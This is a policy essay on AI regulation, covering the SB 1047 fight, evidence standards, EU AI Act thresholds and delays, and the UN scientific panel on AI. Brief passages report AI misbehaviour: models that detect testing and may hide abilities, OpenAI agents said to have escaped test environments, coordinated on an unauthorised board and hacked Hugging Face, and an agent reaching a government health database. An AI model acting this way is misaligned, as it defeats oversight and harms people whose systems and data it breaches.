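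Some opponents of California's SB 1047 disputed the forecast of harm. Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology, wrote in 2024 that there was "little scientific evidence" of mass casualties from advanced models. In the R Street Institute's *Coalition Urges Governor Newsom To Consider Vetoing SB 1047* (2024), a group of trade associations and think tanks called the harms "entirely theoretical" because nobody had yet used such a model to cause mass deaths. That is weak evidence about the future, since it would be true until the first such attack.

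State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, answered Lofgren four days later. In *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047*, Wiener (2024) cited the developers' own warnings and biosecurity experts who had tested current models. Lofgren had also objected that the bill relied on federal safety guidance that did not exist yet. Wiener pointed to a recent federal draft and said a legislature that waited for completely clear standards would never legislate.

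Lofgren thought SB 1047 neglected present harms such as deepfakes. Wiener listed nine other California bills on such harms and said that some of the technology companies opposing SB 1047 also opposed some or all of the state's other AI bills. If so, those companies probably had reasons besides a lack of evidence, since everyone agreed that deepfakes existed.

Two leading AI developers took the danger seriously but still objected to the bill. OpenAI (2024) argued that the federal government should manage risks to national security, and did not call the harms hypothetical. In July Anthropic (2024) described catastrophes as "still hypothetical" but thought it very likely that models would soon be capable of causing them. It objected mainly that the state could penalise a company before any harm had occurred, even though nobody yet knew which precautions worked. Legislators then amended the bill,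 and in August Anthropic (2024) wrote that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs".

Other opponents said less about whether the harm would happen. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Newsom Letter SB 1047* (2024) called the bill's requirements "premature". Andreessen Horowitz (2024), a venture capital firm that had invested in nearly 100 AI developers, argued that the law already banned the worst misuse. The table separates views on the predicted harm from other complaints.

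| Critic | View of the predicted harm | Other complaints |
|---|---|---|
| Lofgren | Little evidence for it | Missing standards, liability for open models, competitiveness |
| R Street Institute and allies | Theoretical | Compliance costs, unclear scope |
| Andreessen Horowitz | Already illegal to cause | Liability, cost to startups, no agreed safety metrics, China |
| U.S. Chamber of Commerce | Potential risks, but rules premature | Duplication of federal work |
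| OpenAI | A matter for federal agencies | Conflicting state laws, the American lead over China |
| Anthropic, July 2024 | Hypothetical now, likely soon | Enforcement before harm, a new state agency |

Legislators can deal with many of the complaints in the last column by rewriting a bill, as they did for some of Anthropic's. Rewriting does much less to satisfy an opponent who thinks the harm will never happen.

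### Newsom's veto

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In his veto message, Newsom (2024) agreed that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, but rejected any solution "not informed by an empirical trajectory analysis" of AI systems. He did not say what result would justify a law. He also criticised the bill for covering only the largest models, because smaller, specialised ones might prove just as dangerous. That is a reason for a broader law, though he also thought this one too strict on basic uses of large models.

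Wiener replied in a California State Senate press release that any suggestion that the bill lacked an empirical basis was "patently absurd". Newsom had asked the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li and other experts to do the missing analysis, according to Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024).

### How a high standard of proof can hide a risk

People who call for "evidence-based AI policy" generally want strong evidence of harm before governments adopt demanding rules. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) quotes Lofgren and Newsom as examples, and argues that this standard will miss some risks because the available evidence is a biased sample.

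Companies decide what to disclose, and after Microsoft's chatbot Bing Chat threatened users in 2023, the company fixed the problem but never published a report on its cause. Researchers also study what they can measure, and an openly racist answer is easier to find than a subtle bias. There is no data on an unprecedented disaster until it happens. The space shuttle Challenger had flown nine successful missions before it exploded in 1986, and that record made it easier for engineers to neglect safety warnings.

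Casper and colleagues also compare the debate with earlier ones. In 1965 a cancer doctor told Congress to take no action on tobacco without "reasonably positive evidence", and in 1990 the physicist Fred Singer called climate science "too uncertain to justify drastic action". Lofgren's letter closely resembles these statements, but a sincere sceptic would use much the same words. The paper gives more specific evidence about interests. A 2024 article calling for evidence-based AI policy did not list the ties that five of its seventeen authors had to AI companies. In October 2024 the article gained a note that several authors had unlisted affiliations, still without naming them.

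Their solution is to require companies to produce the missing evidence. They distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with an AI system, from process regulation, which governs how they go about it. Weak evidence may justify postponing a ban on a type of model, but it makes a duty to test models and report the results more useful. The paper proposes fifteen measures of this kind, among them:

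- registering the most capable models with the government;
- publishing internal and independent risk assessments;
- reporting serious incidents;
- protecting whistleblowers.

According to the paper, the EU had nine of the fifteen fully in place in February 2025, and the United States had one, a government AI safety institute. Without legal duties, companies have a reason to avoid writing dangers down. The paper quotes published legal advice warning that an engineer's email about a design flaw could later help someone sue the company.

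The paper accepts that these duties could lead to stricter rules later, but argues that this would happen only if the new information persuaded lawmakers. It is less convincing when it calls the burden of registration "practically negligible" and then suggests that the other duties it proposes would also be light. Registration is cheap, but an independent risk assessment may not be. Andreessen Horowitz had already complained that competitors could use public records requests to obtain confidential reports filed under SB 1047.

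### The California report and the law of 2025

In June 2025, the experts Newsom had asked for advice published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025). They argued that evidence includes simulations, tests in which experts attack a model, and comparisons with past technologies, as well as harm that has already occurred. They pointed out that nobody needs to see a nuclear weapon explode to predict that it would do enormous damage.

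Li was one of the report's leaders and Rishi Bommasani one of its main writers. Both had signed the 2024 article that Casper and colleagues criticised. Yet the two groups reached similar conclusions about transparency, independent assessment, incident reports and whistleblowers. They differed more in tone and caution. Bommasani and colleagues endorsed no particular bill, and advised lawmakers to focus on marginal risk, the danger AI adds beyond that of existing tools such as search engines. Martin Casado, a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, had also called for a focus on marginal risk when arguing against new rules. Since people with different aims make this demand, it is poor evidence of a wish to delay.

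The California experts also studied tobacco and energy companies, and examined the Exxon projections. They warned against assuming that AI companies have the same motives, and noted that many AI companies publish safety plans. The tobacco history is relevant to the argument that only the federal government should regulate AI. When some states tried to require stronger warnings, a weaker federal rule overrode them. In 1966 manufacturers had to print only that smoking "may be hazardous", although their own research had confirmed the harm.

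The report found that the evidence on AI had changed quickly since the veto. An OpenAI model had outperformed 94% of expert virologists on a test, and several companies had reported that their models were approaching danger levels in biology or hacking. But experts still disagreed about when serious harm might occur, with estimates ranging from months to decades.

On 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto, Newsom signed SB 53. It requires large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, and it protects whistleblowers. Newsom had asked for evidence and signed a law after receiving it, which is consistent with sincere doubt. But SB 53 also left out the liability rules and compulsory audits that companies had disliked, so the evidence may not be why he changed his position. The law kept a threshold of 10^26 operations, which suggests that Newsom could accept a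 computing threshold if it carried lighter duties.

### The evidence companies give to regulators

Companies that want policy to rest on evidence might be expected to supply plenty of it. In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) examined what businesses and others submitted when American federal agencies asked for comments on AI. The researchers collected 13,698 comments on 40 proposed rules and requests for information from ten agencies. They removed very short comments, duplicates and unreadable files, then used an AI model to extract the citations from the remaining 2,664.

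Universities, governments, campaign groups and trade associations cited 1.7 to 2.4 times as many sources as businesses did in comments of equal length. Universities cited about eight times as many research articles. Businesses mostly cited websites and were no more likely than other groups to cite their own work. Across all groups, 38 organisations of various kinds made 55% of the self-citations. The study therefore gives little support to the fear that companies overwhelm regulators with technical papers.

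Tran and colleagues go further and suggest that companies' calls for evidence-based policy are "a potential delay tactic". Their data cannot show this, because the researchers did not record whether a comment supported or opposed a rule or asked for more evidence. A company that explains how much an audit would cost may have no reason to cite a research article. The finding does weaken the claim that companies contribute especially well-documented arguments, at least in public comments.

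### The EU's computing threshold and postponed duties

The EU's AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, and for AI in sensitive uses, such as hiring. In November 2023, late in the negotiations, France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules for general-purpose models and proposed codes of conduct instead. France and Germany each had a promising developer to protect, Mistral in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany. The compromise put the heaviest duties on models that pose "systemic" risks, and the law presumes that a model poses them if its training took more than 10^25 operations.

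With a computing-power threshold, negotiators did not have to agree on which models would become dangerous, but the dispute continued. Critics object to the threshold for conflicting reasons. One is that computing power is a poor measure of danger, because developers keep finding ways to build capable models with less of it. The California experts cited the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 as an example. Newsom's point about small models raises the same concern, that a threshold will miss some dangerous models.

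Andreessen Horowitz had the opposite worry about California's thresholds, that they would soon catch too much. It cited an estimate that the computing power used to train AI models was growing 4.1 times a year. At that rate, a tenfold increase takes about 20 months:

ln(10) / ln(4.1) ≈ 1.63 years

The firm recalled that American export controls written for supercomputers in the 1990s would have covered today's smartphones. The rapid growth it predicted occurred. Very few models exceeded the EU's threshold when the EU settled on it, but by June 2025 the research group Epoch AI had counted more than 30 that did.

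Both objections are reasons to revise a threshold regularly. Under the AI Act, the European Commission can change the threshold, include a model below it, or accept a company's argument that a model above it should be excluded. Casper and colleagues defend thresholds for procedural duties because the main consequence of a mistake is that a company does some unnecessary paperwork. A mistaken threshold for a ban would do more damage.

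In 2026 the EU postponed its rules for sensitive uses of AI. The table lists the changes, with new dates from *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (Mills, 2026).

| Duty | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Rules for high-risk uses, such as hiring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Rules for high-risk AI inside regulated products | 2 August 2027 | August 2028 |
| Telling people that they are dealing with an AI system | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |

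The European Parliament approved the changes in June. Their stated aim was to support companies in complying with the law while keeping its main provisions, according to the Parliament's *AI Act* (2026). Governments gave final approval at the end of the month, according to EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026).

This dispute was mainly about cost and missing standards. The Commission had first proposed, in November 2025, to start the high-risk duties once technical standards were available, because the European bodies that write them were running late. Companies can hardly show that they meet unfinished standards. But Raposo (2026), a scholar who considers the Act too demanding, argued in the legal critique *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the EU had only gained time without fixing the underlying problems. If the standards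 are late again, companies will be able to make the same argument in 2027.

Not all the changes favoured companies. Philip Haynes, a professor of public policy, notes in ALFIE's *EU AI Act implementation* that the same package widened the restrictions on sexual deepfakes. The harm from these deepfakes was already visible, so nobody had to forecast it.

### What sincere sceptics argue

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, are among the best-known sceptics of forecasts about catastrophic AI. In their 2024 book *AI Snake Oil*, they argued that estimating the probability of disaster from human-level AI was not meaningful, because there were no past cases to calibrate the estimate against. This is a serious objection. A weather forecaster can check a 30% chance of rain against hundreds of similar days, but nobody can do that for an event that has never happened.

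In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish progress in AI methods from the slower work of building useful products and the still slower process by which organisations change to use them. Factories took decades to reorganise around electric motors. Narayanan and Kapoor expect a similar pace for AI, especially where mistakes can kill people, which would give society time to adapt.

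They accept that AI can do harm, but think governments should prepare to withstand many kinds of failure instead of trying to keep most people from getting powerful models. They argue that such restrictions would concentrate power in a few companies and leave society more fragile if a dangerous model escaped control. They also favour incident reporting, whistleblower protection and other ways to reduce uncertainty, which they would have little reason to do if they only wanted to delay regulation, since the evidence could prove them wrong.

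Rapid progress since 2025 is only limited evidence against their view, because a model can become very capable before many organisations rely on it. Their argument is weaker where it assumes that danger also spreads slowly. A hacker can use a new model on the day of its release, before hospitals or banks have reorganised to use it.

### How the forecasts turned out

In a letter of August 2024, Anthropic said it expected serious misuse of AI in fields such as hacking and biology, perhaps in as little as one to three years. Fifteen months later, in November 2025, the company reported that Chinese state-sponsored hackers had used its model to do most of the work in a spying campaign against about 30 organisations. The forecast about hacking was therefore good, although Anthropic was reporting on its own product.

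The record on biology is mixed. In February 2025 Anthropic saw a "substantial probability" that its next model would need stronger safeguards against helping to make weapons. It had added them by May because it could not rule out that they were needed. In April OpenAI wrote that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. But *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong and colleagues, 2026) reported a trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory, in which help from AI models made no significant difference to whether they completed a core set of tasks. A model that beats virologists on a written test may still be of little use to a beginner doing laboratory work. The trial tested mid-2025 models, so it can't show what later ones would do.

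Cautious assessments have also gone out of date. In June 2025 the California experts reported that most specialists thought models could not independently carry out programming projects lasting several days. Thirteen months later, Jarred Sumner's *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026) described how Anthropic's model, supervised by one engineer, moved a program of about 535,000 lines into another programming language in 11 days. The model did not work entirely alone, but a lawmaker still relying on the 2025 assessment would have had a badly outdated view of what models could do.

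Some forecasters who predicted rapid AI progress later moved their dates back. In April 2025 the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research and far surpasses humans by the end of 2027. In November 2025 Kokotajlo said progress was somewhat slower than in the scenario and gave a date of around 2030.

In August 2025 David Sacks, the White House's adviser on AI, used the apparent slowdown in AI progress to argue that "doomer narratives" had been wrong. He wrote that no leading model had raced ahead of the others by improving itself. President Trump had already revoked the previous administration's order on AI safety that January, so the slowdown may have made the administration's policy easier to defend, but it cannot have been the original reason for it.

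In May 2025 Ursula von der Leyen, the European Commission's president, said that AI was now expected to approach human reasoning in 2026. Officials had once expected this around 2050. Six months later the Commission proposed postponing its rules for high-risk AI, so the proposed delay did not depend on a belief that AI was developing slowly.

### The predicted race with China

A forecast of rapid progress can also become a reason not to regulate. In August 2024 Andreessen Horowitz wrote that Chinese companies were quickly catching up with American ones. It called this "the worst time" for new burdens, given AI's importance to the economy and national security. OpenAI also warned that the United States needed to keep its lead over China. In July 2025 the White House titled its AI plan *Winning the Race*.

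The argument depends on three forecasts: AI will matter enough for second place to be dangerous, China will be close behind, and the proposed rule will slow American developers enough to change the result. The forecast about China has held up fairly well. By March 2025 the California experts were listing models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Tencent among the most capable.

The claim about the bill's effects was weaker, and it was never tested because the bill was vetoed. Lofgren and Andreessen Horowitz predicted that developers would leave California or withhold their models, and pointed out that Meta was already withholding some from Europe. Wiener replied that opponents had made the same prediction about California's privacy law and had been wrong. He also wrote that leaving would not help developers, because the bill would apply to any developer that did business in the state. Andreessen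 Horowitz disputed that reading.

Opponents also demanded stronger proof for forecasts of harm than for forecasts of economic loss. The R Street Institute and its allies dismissed mass-casualty attacks as theoretical but called the damage to California's economy "all too real". The bill had not yet become law, so the industrial decline they predicted was also unproven, although compliance costs are easier to predict than a catastrophe.

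Fear of a race is a reason not to restrain one country alone. It should make a treaty that also binds China more attractive, provided each side can check that the other is complying. A government that cites the race but refuses to discuss joint limits helps cause the race it predicts. Its concern may still be sincere, because training a model is easier to hide than building a missile silo, and a country that kept its promise could fall behind one that cheated.

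### The bills in Congress in December 2026

Congress had not passed a law on frontier AI by early December 2026. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes three main proposals: Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up model evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act would let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow, but most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

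Companies that opposed SB 1047 in 2024, saying they wanted federal rules instead, can now show they meant it by supporting these three federal bills or trying to improve them. But none of the bills would override stronger state laws, so companies could still object that they would have to follow different rules in different states.

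## AI governance at the United Nations and the AI summits

Governments have discussed international rules for AI mainly at a series of summits that began in Britain in 2023 and at the United Nations, which appointed a scientific panel on AI in February 2026. Neither has produced binding limits. At both, independent experts gave governments an assessment of how AI was likely to develop, so we can check whether the governments that resist AI rules do so because they doubt the forecasts.

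### From Bletchley to Delhi

Britain held the first summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023 and devoted it to the safety of frontier AI. The United States, China, 26 other countries and the European Union signed a declaration warning of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models. At the second summit, in Seoul in May 2024, governments gave innovation and inclusion the same prominence as safety. Sixteen companies promised to say in advance what level of risk would stop them from releasing a model.

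France called its February 2025 summit the AI Action Summit. About sixty countries signed a statement on access, jobs and sustainability that included little about catastrophic risk. The United States and Britain refused to sign, for different reasons. The American vice-president, JD Vance, said he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. Britain complained that the statement was unclear on global governance and did too little to address national security. India named its February 2026 meeting the AI Impact Summit and made safe and trusted AI one of seven themes, most of which concerned adoption and development.

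AI models became much more capable over the same period, so falling confidence in the forecasts does not explain the change of subject very well. The choice of host probably explains more, since France and India both wanted to build AI industries. By the time of the Paris summit, the United States also had a new administration that regarded safety rules as a burden.

### The International AI Safety Report

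The governments at Bletchley also commissioned a scientific assessment, chaired by Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and one of the most cited researchers in the field. An interim version appeared at the Seoul summit, and the first full *International AI Safety Report* (2025) came out just before the Paris summit. Thirty countries, the UN, the EU and the OECD each nominated an adviser, but the roughly 100 contributing experts had full discretion over the text. The report made no policy recommendations.

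In their central forecast, the experts wrote that general-purpose AI could advance "slowly, rapidly, or extremely rapidly" in the coming months and years, and that both expert opinion and the evidence supported each possibility, as the Australian law firm Gilbert + Tobin noted in a commentary. They disagreed about whether developers could keep improving models by training them with more computing power and data. This was an honest account of their disagreement, but a government that wanted to wait could cite "slowly" and one that wanted rules could cite "extremely rapidly".

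The experts published a second edition, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), in February 2026. The British government's AI Security Institute provides the report's secretariat, so a government that distrusts Britain has a reason to discount the report. A panel appointed by the whole General Assembly is harder to dismiss on those grounds.

### A panel whose text governments do not approve

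In August 2025 the General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. Its forty members serve for three years and must publish an annual assessment and shorter briefs on urgent subjects. They summarise existing research and do not prescribe policy. The resolution limits their work to non-military uses of AI, so their first report leaves out autonomous weapons.

Governments approve the IPCC's summaries and set its timetable, but they can do neither for the AI panel. Tony Oweke, who represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in the UN's AI negotiations, describes the dispute over this independence in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* (2026). Developing countries wanted governments to have a loose supervisory role and more say in nominating experts, while wealthy countries strongly opposed any channel for government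 influence. Both sides wanted to keep out the big technology companies. Both also wanted to limit the UN's own staff to administrative support, because UN agencies compete with one another for mandates and money.

Governments could not agree on detailed rules, so they passed a vague resolution that did not say how the AI panel would adopt its procedures. In the IPCC, a meeting of all member governments decides how experts handle conflicts of interest and approve reports. Because the AI panel is independent, it has no government-accepted rules to point to if someone challenges its methods.

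### The vote of February 2026

The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, proposed forty names for its artificial intelligence panel, and the United States asked for a recorded vote on them. The General Assembly approved the list by 117 votes to 2, according to the UN press summary *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. The United States and Paraguay voted against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained.

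The American delegate first raised sovereignty and called the panel and a related forum, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". She said the UN should focus on peace, human rights and humanitarian aid, and not try to "regulate or stifle" technologies that would determine economic and strategic competition this century.

Ukraine supported the panel but objected to Russia's nominee, who it said helped manage a large state-owned bank. Britain voted for the list and asked the members to settle what the resolution had left open by agreeing on and publishing procedures for writing reports, using evidence and handling differences of opinion.

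### What the panel said about AI's progress

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) published its preliminary report on 1 July 2026, less than five months after the vote, and found that progress had not slowed and might be accelerating. In 16 months the best score on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very hard questions, had risen from 8% to 45%. The best score on one set of research-level mathematics problems had risen from 19% in January 2025 to 88% in 2026. An index that combines about forty such tests had climbed by 15.3 points a year since April 2024, compared with 8.1 points a year before that.

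The panel also cited research on how long a software task an AI agent can complete, measured by the time a human expert would need. That length had been doubling every four to seven months. If the trend continued, the panel wrote, agents would soon complete tasks that take programmers days or weeks. The time needed to get from one task length to another is:

months = doubling time × log₂(target length ÷ starting length)

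An agent that can do four-hour tasks would need 3.3 doublings to manage a forty-hour week of work, which would take about 13 months at the faster rate and 23 at the slower one. The ten-month gap would matter a good deal to a company planning a product, but less to treaty negotiators, who would probably still be negotiating on either date.

The panel was vaguer about the more distant future. It expected larger models and early agents in the short term, networks of agents that can reason about causes in the medium term, and self-improving agents and "exponential acceleration of the technology" in the long term. It gave no years or probabilities for these stages, and it said shortages of energy and good data could hold back progress. A forecast without dates is hard for opponents to disprove, but negotiators cannot use it to decide when a rule should take effect.

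### How the panel reported disagreement

Under its mandate, the panel must document both consensus and disagreement. Its report describes the text as a "broad consensus" and adds that no member has to endorse every point. This wording prevents one member from vetoing a finding, a danger that biological weapons negotiators face in designing their own science body. But it does not show which findings members disputed, or how many members disputed them.

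The report was more precise about economics. Some economists expect AI to add less than 1% to productivity over ten years, while others expect it to raise output by 5 to 7%. In one scenario of full automation, output grows tenfold and wages fall sharply. A survey of economists and other forecasters found that most of their disagreement about economic results remained even when they assumed the same rate of technical progress. A government could therefore fully accept the panel's view of AI capabilities and still have no agreed forecast of how those capabilities would affect its workers.

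On biological weapons, the panel wrote that AI was lowering the expertise needed to develop dangerous agents, but that the extent of the risk remained "poorly understood". This is a fair summary, given the mixed results of the virology test and the laboratory trial with novices.

### Evidence that may come too late

The panel's central warning was about an "evidence dilemma", in which policymakers need evidence to make good decisions but may be unable to prevent the harm by the time they have it. Guterres went further at the launch, saying that "the cost of waiting is rising" and urging leaders to act without delay, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026).

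The panel gave several reasons why the evidence lags. Companies design most of the safety tests for their own models and choose which results to share with governments. Models now score almost perfectly on many older tests, so those tests can no longer show which of two very capable models is better. Some models can detect when they are being tested and might hide a dangerous ability. Better monitoring after release, harder tests and access for outside evaluators would help, and the panel called the dilemma "serious but not insurmountable".

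The panel cited the 2026 Safety Report for this warning. Bengio chairs that report and co-chairs the panel with the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa. The two documents therefore should not count as independent confirmation of each other. The argument can stand without either, because it depends on how quickly AI changes and how slowly governments collect data, both of which outsiders can check.

In September the panel published a brief on a July incident. According to *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), by New York University's Center on International Cooperation, a group of autonomous agents built by OpenAI broke out of their testing environments, coordinated through an unauthorised message board and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The panel gave governments an account of the incident in about two months, faster than the IPCC's procedures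 would allow, but its briefs get less scientific scrutiny than its annual reports.

### The attacks on the panel's authority

Oweke points out that four of the panel's forty members hold their main jobs at large American technology companies, and doubts that governments can keep the panel free of the industry's influence. The United Nations says that members serve in a personal capacity, independent of any government, company or institution. They still have an interest in the outcome, since their employers may gain or lose from what the panel writes. However, four members cannot control a group of forty, and people who work at the companies know things about frontier models that outsiders do not.

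The panel's funding has also drawn criticism. Ahmed (2026), in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel's Ties*, reported that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic. According to the British news site's headline, the UN acknowledged "conflicts" of interest. The panel states in its report that its members alone decided the content. Donor ties are a good reason for full disclosure but weak evidence that a particular finding is wrong. The direction of any bias is also unclear, because an investor in an AI company might welcome a finding that the technology is advancing quickly but would probably not welcome the panel's complaint that companies write their own safety tests.

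A third criticism concerns the definition of AI. *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI* (Salvaggio, 2026) compares this definition with earlier ones. The table shows how the references to people disappeared.

| Definition | Where a system's objectives come from | How it gets its autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| OECD, 2019 | "Human-defined objectives" | "Designed to operate" with it |
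| OECD, 2023 | "Explicit or implicit objectives" | Systems "vary" in it |
| EU AI Act, 2024 | "Explicit or implicit objectives" | "Designed to operate" with it |
| UN panel, 2026 | Not mentioned | Systems have "varying degrees" of it |

The panel wrote that AI systems "perceive, learn and act". Salvaggio argues that such language describes AI as if it happened without developers, and that governments that adopt it may overlook who is responsible. He also thinks Bengio's warnings about catastrophe help the industry by advertising how powerful its products are.

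The point about wording is sound, but its practical effect may be small. The EU's definition does not name the developer either, but the AI Act defines providers and deployers separately and gives duties to each. Salvaggio acknowledges that the panel, in its discussion of online persuasion, called design and deployment decisions the primary drivers of harm. The panel justified its loose definition by calling AI "a moving target". A loose definition is reasonable in a scientific survey, but in a treaty it would soon lead to disputes over whether simple devices such as thermostats meet its criteria of perceiving, learning and acting.

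### The Global Dialogue and the November vote

The Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which the General Assembly created together with the panel, first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, co-chaired by El Salvador and Estonia. It is a forum for discussion and does not negotiate a treaty. The panel had published its report five days earlier to give delegates a common starting point. The next Dialogue will be in New York in May 2027, when the panel's first full annual report should be ready.

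Before then, Russia introduced a resolution on AI in the General Assembly's Second Committee, which deals with economic questions and includes every UN member. The draft affirmed the UN's role in bringing countries together to discuss non-military AI, and addressed support for the panel and the Dialogue. Belarus, Burkina Faso, North Korea and Nicaragua co-sponsored it, according to the Russian newspaper Kommersant (2026). Dmitry Chumakov, Russia's deputy ambassador, said its supporters wanted a digital future free from the dictates of a few countries and corporations. Its sponsors also wanted developing countries to have wider access to the technology, according to the Russian state news site Vesti (2026).

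The committee approved the draft in late November by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions. EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026) summarises the objections recorded in the UN's press release.

| Country or group | Objection |
|---|---|
| United States | The draft favoured particular technologies and approaches |
| European Union | It departed from an earlier commitment and tried to influence a separate UN digital process before substantive talks |
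| United Kingdom | It did not have consensus |
| Canada, Australia and New Zealand | Mainly procedural |
| Zambia, which abstained | Poorer countries had no secured resources to take part in the next Dialogue |

Russia replied that the draft created no duplicate processes. Cuba said that developing countries needed a real part in making AI and setting its rules. Mexico voted in favour but asked governments to respect the mandates they had already given the panel and the Dialogue, which suggests that the opponents' worry about procedure was not just an excuse.

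A year earlier, the same committee had approved a text on information technology for development by 174 votes to 2, with one abstention, according to the United Nations' *List of proposals contained in the report of the Second Committee* (2025). The comparison is rough because the subjects differ, but governments in this committee can evidently agree on technology when the text and its sponsor are less divisive. The General Assembly was due to consider the Russian draft in December.

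### What the resistance rests on

None of these objections involves disputing what AI can do or how fast it is improving. In its February statement, the United States even predicted that such technologies would decide the economic and strategic competition of the century, and it used that forecast as a reason to keep the UN away from AI. Better evidence of rapid progress could therefore strengthen American resistance.

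The American government did make another kind of forecast, about what the UN bodies would become. At a Security Council meeting on frontier AI in September 2026, the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, said that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". The panel has no regulatory power and the Dialogue cannot bind its participants, but the fear has some basis. Although the panel is not supposed to prescribe policy, its first report said that agentic AI "demands action" and called a UN-based platform "one promising option" for continuing talks between companies, governments and scientists.

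American distrust of the UN is not permanent. In March 2024, under President Biden, the United States led a resolution on safe and trustworthy AI that more than 120 countries backed and the General Assembly adopted without a vote (UN News, *General Assembly adopts landmark resolution on artificial intelligence*, 2024). Models were much less capable then. The American government became more hostile to UN work on AI as evidence of rapid progress grew, so the change of administration explains the shift much better than doubt about the technology does.

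Rivalry seems to have mattered more in the November vote. Canada, Australia, Norway and Switzerland had joined an EU statement welcoming the panel in February, but all four opposed a Russian text on support for it. Their procedural complaints may be sincere, and it is hard to tell how they would have voted if another country had sponsored the same text. Russia's draft excluded military AI, and in the same month Russia was resisting binding rules on autonomous weapons in Geneva, so it could present itself as a champion of AI governance without accepting any limit on its armed forces.

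Forecasts had a larger role in the Security Council. France, which called the September meeting, argued that AI makes dangerous knowledge about hacking, biology and chemistry easier to obtain, and therefore falls within the Council's responsibility for peace and security. A government that wanted to keep AI off the Council's agenda would have a reason to dispute the claim about AI's capabilities. Kratsios instead objected to global governance. On the same day, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had gained access to a government health database.

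By then some of the predicted loss of control had already happened, without changing the American position on the UN. The United States never gave doubt about AI's capabilities as the reason for that position, so this is not bad faith. It was also willing to address some of the risk elsewhere. The Center on International Cooperation reports that the United States and China reached a narrow agreement on AI incidents outside the UN's processes, although they took opposite positions on global governance in the Council.

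## When waiting for better forecasts is rational

A government may have good reason to want better evidence before it accepts a rule, because acting too early can mean spending a great deal to prevent a harm that was never going to happen. In the 1970s, economists worked out the conditions under which waiting makes sense, and a general wish for more research does not meet them.

### The value of keeping a choice open

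*Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) and a separate paper by the economist Claude Henry from the same year analyze irreversible decisions, such as clearing a forest. Someone who expects to learn more about the forest should sometimes leave it standing for now, even if clearing it looks better on average. Economists call the gain from waiting "option value."

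The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a manual on cost-benefit analysis, gives an example. If the forest turns out to contain something precious, such as useful genes, preserving it is worth 320 and clearing it later is worth 140. If it turns out to be ordinary, preserving it is worth only 60, and clearing it later is still worth 140. Suppose both outcomes are equally likely. A government that leaves the forest alone for now but has to fix its later plan today should choose preservation, which is worth 190 on average. A government that can wait for the answer will preserve a precious forest and clear an ordinary one, which is worth 230 on average. The option value is the difference, 40:

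option value = E[max(P, C)] − max(E[P], E[C])

Here P and C are the values of preserving and clearing, and E is the average over possible outcomes. *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (Fisher, 1997) shows that this value is never negative. It is positive only if the government learns something and can still act on it. A delegation that asks for two more years of study should therefore be able to say what the study might find and how that might change its government's decision.

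Option value can support either side of a dispute over regulation, because waiting can mean delaying an activity, such as clearing a forest, or delaying a restriction, such as a limit on a chemical that factories go on making in the meantime. The OECD chapter cites research that found option value in postponing genetically modified crops in Europe, which is an argument for restraint. On climate change, it notes that governments cannot recover the money they spend on cutting emissions or the climate they had before the warming.

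The argument favours whichever choice is easier to reverse. A developer that publishes an AI model for anyone to download cannot get the copies back, while a government can drop a testing requirement next year. But a treaty can also be hard to reverse. When decisions require consensus, one state can block a rule's repeal as well as its adoption, so a cautious government has some reason to hesitate before agreeing to a rule that may prove bad.

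Economists have few estimates of how large option value is in practice. The OECD chapter describes a study of Costa Rican forests in which option value justified some extra conservation but mattered much less than ordinary questions, such as how to count the forests' benefits to the rest of the world.

### Collingridge's dilemma

A government that waits also needs to be able to act later. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, doubted that it usually could. His book *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) argues that society can control a technology in its early stages but does not yet know enough about its harms to justify doing so. The other half of the dilemma, as quoted in Genus and Stirling's *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, is that "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow".

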